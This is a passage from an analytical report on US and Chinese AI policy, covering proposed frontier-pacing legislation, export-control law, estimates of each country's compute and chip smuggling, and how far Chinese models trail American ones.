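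Amodei went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His outline for legislation would give the government power to block risky training, and would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his September call for a slowdown, but that does not commit them to this plan. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to its own advantage. Trump told foreign leaders in November that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation".

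### Legal checks in the two countries

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse | Companies can decline contracts, investments and pledges, sometimes at a high price, but cannot export without a required license | Companies can look for ways around guidance, but must obey a formal order |
| Can a court review it? | Usually, but hardly at all for export controls | Companies can sue agencies, but not over a security review of foreign investment |
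| Is the rule public? | Export rules are public; individual licenses are not | Rules on chatbots and model exports are public; limits on Nvidia chips are not |
| Which input it reaches | Mostly chips, with some capital and data | Chips, capital, people and finished models |

Export controls are Washington's greatest power over AI, and the one American courts are least able to check. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue rules without first seeking public comment, and exempts its decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies generally use to challenge federal agencies. A chipmaker can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority, but it cannot easily argue that a decision was unreasonable.

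Like China's government in the Manus case, an American president can block a foreign purchase on security grounds, and no court may review that judgment. But after President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, an appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. China's planning agency undid the Manus sale with a one-line statement, and Chinese law makes such security decisions final.

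In October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of its largest models. The United States moved in the opposite direction within about a month, when BIS removed its control on model weights in November.

In August 2025 Greg Ip of *The Wall Street Journal* argued that the United States was moving toward "state capitalism with American characteristics". He cited the government's 15 percent share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue and its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto some of the company's decisions. The Intel stake and the treatment of Anthropic have since strengthened his argument. The counterargument is that American measures are narrower and that companies can contest them. Washington does not tell developers which chips to buy, and it does not test chatbots' political answers before release. A judge blocked much of the action against Anthropic within a month.

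This reply is convincing for model training, in which federal officials hardly intervene. It is less convincing for chip sales, where officials approve foreign buyers one by one, the president has taken a share of the proceeds, and a company that objects has little chance in court.

### Effects on American developers

In its last quarter of licensed shipments to China, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips there, equal to about 4 percent of its total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. Jensen Huang, who has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, said in April that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Lost sales leave Nvidia less money for research and give its Chinese rivals more customers. But while chips are scarce, the factory capacity that would have served China can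 serve American developers instead, and the January rule is meant to guarantee this. For now, the controls probably do little to slow frontier development in the United States and may speed it up slightly. Losing Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia more if demand for chips fell.

The controls have also changed whom companies serve. A cloud company in Singapore or Malaysia that wants a steady supply of Nvidia chips has good reason to turn away large Chinese customers or keep their computing separate. Nvidia has created a board committee on national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the first chair of Nvidia's board, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Chinese developers have adjusted too. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues' *U.S. Technological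 Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) found that their engagement with open-source language-model projects rose around the main American policy changes.

Safety reviews have caused American developers little delay so far, because the accord imposes no waiting period. Amodei's proposal could delay them more. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two to three months of the roughly seven-month American lead that Zhao estimated in February, if Chinese developers did not wait as well. That is an upper estimate, because developers could keep working with their older models during the wait. A delay before public release would have a different effect, because withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues. An American business, for example, could use a Chinese open-weight model while it waited.

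Federal purchasing could steer developers toward military work, but the sums are small. Anthropic's defense contract was worth at most $200 million, which a company of its size can afford to lose. The supply-chain designation was a bigger threat because it could also have cost Anthropic business with companies that work for the Pentagon. A young developer with one or two large customers would probably have accepted Hegseth's terms.

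## Whether state support shows in computing power and models

If public money or state direction has changed the pace of frontier AI, the effect should appear first in each country's compute and later in the quality of its models. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its best models trail American ones by only months. Something besides the amount of compute must explain much of China's progress, which makes it harder to attribute that progress to subsidies for chips and data centers.

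### How much compute each country has

Most public counts of computing power come from Epoch AI, which converts different chips into H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions that operations per second do not capture everything. The unit leaves out memory speed, the links between chips and software quality. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so the unit probably overstates the performance of Chinese hardware.

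| What Epoch AI counted | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known GPU clusters | About 75% | 15% | May 2025 |
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | October 2026 |
| AI compute by owner | 71% for five companies alone | Not compared here | End of 2025 |

The Epoch AI cluster figures come from a list of individual sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which describes the list, estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because the list's coverage is limited and information on China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

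The delivery figures, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, rely on customs records and estimates of China's own production. The 15 percent share comes from a list of large clusters and the 10 percent share from a count of deliveries, so the lower figure does not mean that China's share fell.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates ownership by dividing total chip sales among buyers, using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A chip that ByteDance rented from Oracle in Malaysia, for example, would be Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

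Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These five chip designers supply most of the world's AI compute, but the data omit smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon and so probably understate China's total more than America's.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling makes the Chinese total much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Tracing chips that disappeared from legitimate sales channels gives an estimate of about 530,000, while multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales gives about 700,000.

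The tracing method depends heavily on two allegations, which make up about nine-tenths of the compute on Epoch AI's list. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The second concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, though Nvidia reportedly found only about 86,000 at its sites. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI assumes could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

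These figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, out of roughly 22 million worldwide. Including smuggled chips, China had between 7 and 13 percent of the total. Smuggling therefore matters a great deal to Chinese developers but leaves the American lead largely intact.

None of this includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, seems to have depended on them. The US government says the company bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and rented foreign cloud services to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). In early November 2026, it was reportedly also looking for Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

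Later that month, when Washington announced its rule on remote access, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia (The Information, *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). At $3 to $10 an hour per chip, that sum would rent between 1,700 and 5,700 chips for a year. Bloomberg obtained documents showing that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips inside China, but the company disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

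### What Chinese factories add

Chinese state support is easiest to see in domestic chip production. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s. The 2026 chips would increase the compute China had at the end of 2025 by almost half. The state-backed Big Fund invested in SMIC, which makes most of the newest Ascend processors, so public money probably contributed to this growth, as did American export controls, which left Chinese buyers with few alternatives.

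Nvidia, however, will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world had a year earlier. Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of that, or 6 percent at the most favorable end of Epoch AI's range. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, that could be true only if Nvidia's output grew more than sevenfold from 2026 to 2027.

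Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. About a third of its 2026 chips use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. Half are 950PR chips, which apparently use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference when an AI model reads a user's prompt, so these chips add much less to China's training capacity than the total suggests. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

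### Empty data centers and scarce chips

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese data centers were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. More than 100 projects had been abandoned in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Chinese developers were complaining of a chip shortage at the same time.

The percentage is ambiguous because "utilization" can mean the share of racks with servers in them, the share of hours that customers rent, or the share of peak speed that the chips reach. A figure of 25 percent would mean a mostly idle site if it measured hours rented, but mediocre performance if it measured chip speed, because even a busy training cluster may reach only about 40 percent of peak.

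Data centers can sit idle while chips are scarce because the small, scattered sites that local governments built are poorly suited to frontier training, especially if their chips come from different makers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's speed at a third of the price, but was worse value once data transfer speed was included. More public money for small sites would add data centers but do little for frontier models.

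Newer sites look different from the empty halls of 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI used satellite images, in which moving cooling fans leave colored smears, to judge which buildings were running. One report puts rack occupancy in the surrounding district at about 76 percent, though racks can be full while their chips do little work. The site has 7 percent of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 alone has more than half as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025.

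Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, China now has at least one domestic cluster large enough for serious training.

*China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026), from a small market newsletter, reports that only 13.6 percent of the AI projects state-owned China Mobile planned for 2026 are running, mainly because the substations that power them take much longer to arrive than the servers. If that is accurate, David Fishman's remark that grid connection is "a non-issue in China" is too sweeping. Late substations may explain a low share of running projects in 2026, whereas low use in 2025 was more often due to too few customers or the wrong chips.

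### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models took seven months on average to match an American model's score, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier was American. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came close with 145.3 five months later. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0.

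The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put the model about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek had described V4 as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the American models of the time. CAISI placed it nearer the older GPT-5 and concluded that the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Both organizations have an interest in the result, since DeepSeek wants customers and CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls. Epoch AI has no such stake, and its average for the gap is close to CAISI's figure.

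Leaderboards show a smaller gap. Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text in July 2026, and above the newest American models for front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on results like these.

A week later, British and American government testers reported that the same model was well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks that involved breaking into browser software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. These results are compatible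 with the Arena result because Arena measures which answers people prefer, and hacking is one demanding skill that Moonshot may not have trained for.

| Source | Models compared | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese, 2023–2025 | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | CAISI's own tests | About 8 months |
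| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, early 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| Stanford HAI | Best American and best Chinese, spring 2026 | Difference in scores | 2.7% |
| China Daily | Leading models, October 2026 | Not stated | About 3% |

The four-month figure, from Epoch AI (2026), compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. It is relevant to China because Chinese developers make most of the best open-weight models. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.AI, was probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release, though behind the leading American models.

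The percentages are hard to interpret. Stanford's 2025 report used Arena ratings, which work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. If the best American model had a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent would be about 40 points, and people would prefer its answers to the rival's roughly 56 percent of the time. The percentage is a poor guide to how many months the rival needs to catch up.

On Arena, the gap between US and Chinese models fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, according to Stanford's 2025 report. It was 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3 percent "the lowest on record", which cannot be right if it used the same measure. Most of the narrowing seems to have happened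 in 2024, and the gap has since moved up and down without a clear trend.

All these comparisons cover only released models. If an American developer keeps its best model for internal use, the measured gap will shrink even though Chinese developers have made no extra progress.

### What developers say holds them back

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but bans on advanced chips were. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had used less compute to train it.

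At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20 percent. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) contrasted such caution with the popular idea that China was about to catch up. Developers have reasons to blame chips, since doing so might persuade Beijing to allow more Nvidia imports. But the technical report is more credible than a general complaint because it ties a specific weakness to a specific shortage.

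Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed people. If each release still brought the same improvement and American developers kept their pace, Moonshot would fall six months further behind every year. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a milder forecast, a gap of up to nine months. Either way, Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, does not expect subsidized domestic chips to replace foreign ones soon.

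In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability. This seems at first to make chips less important. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

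China has enough chips for a training run of that size. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, the Horinger site could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, if all its chips could work together on one model. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, most of which fail. The shortage may therefore limit Chinese developers' experiments more than it prevents any single training run, which is consistent with Lin's complaint about customers using up the compute.

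### Other reasons Chinese models keep up

Distillation lets AI developers learn from leading rivals without matching their compute. They train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, which had done the compute-intensive reasoning once, on American chips. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model and built 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further.

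An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well. Both sides have a stake in the answer, the official in US policy and the insiders in their industry. Z.AI's experience offers some evidence that distillation matters. According to the Business Times, the company missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at hacking, since a model trained on another model's answers can't learn from answers that model refuses to give, but the government testers did not test this explanation.

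China's skilled researchers are another plausible cause. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report, China produced 41 percent of top AI papers. Chinese public universities train many of these researchers, so the state deserves part of the credit, but for decades of spending on education rather than for compute vouchers. Published research from other countries also helps. If algorithms matter as much as Kaplan thinks, a good paper can help a small developer more than a discount on electricity.

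Competition may also push Chinese developers forward. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. Guidance funds and city governments probably helped create so many Chinese companies, and private investors now support them too. Z.AI listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by July it was worth $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue.

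Each of these causes would narrow the gap even if China had no AI subsidies. A researcher could credit subsidies with part of the progress only by knowing how far behind the same developers would have been without them. The events of late 2026 are not a clean test. Chinese subsidies continued while Washington cut off rented chips, but American companies tightened their defenses against distillation at around the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the loss of rented chips or the loss of distillation was responsible. The most informative developer to watch would be one that rented many foreign chips but distilled little.

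### Open models, low prices and use in industry

Subsidies explain little of Chinese companies' preference for open-weight models. Hangzhou offers a reward of 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for making a model open source, a thousandth of what Moonshot had planned to spend on chips in Indonesia. Commercial reasons are more convincing. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company can run an open model on their own computers, and Alibaba can sell them cloud services to run it on. But open release can also reduce a developer's revenue, because competitors can offer the same model. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Policy may come to matter more, since the export rules that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would make an open release easier to approve than a private installation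 abroad.

The efficiency of Chinese models probably owes more to US export controls on chips than to Chinese state support. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that a shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers toward many of the techniques they later published. Z.AI, for example, says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. The shortage may have made Chinese developers try harder, but developers with plenty of chips also save compute. Stanford HAI reports that carefully selected training data lets OLMo 3.1 Think, a small American model, match xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

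When Kimi K3 came out, it cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8. Cheap electricity cannot explain a discount that large, because power makes up only about 7 percent of the yearly cost of an American data center. Smaller profits, a more efficient design and the domestic price war are more likely causes. Vouchers could lower a developer's costs more than electricity discounts do, but city budgets for them are too small to support low prices across the industry.

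Government policy is more likely to have influenced how industry uses AI. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies issued a plan for AI in manufacturing that encourages companies to train, fine-tune and distill models, which favors small models that a factory can afford to run. The plan directly pushes companies toward applications and away from the largest general models. But many firms must have started using AI before either this plan or the AI Plus program existed. When Zhao reported in February 2026 that 67 percent of Chinese industrial firms had put AI into production, the manufacturing plan was about a month old and the AI Plus program only six months old.
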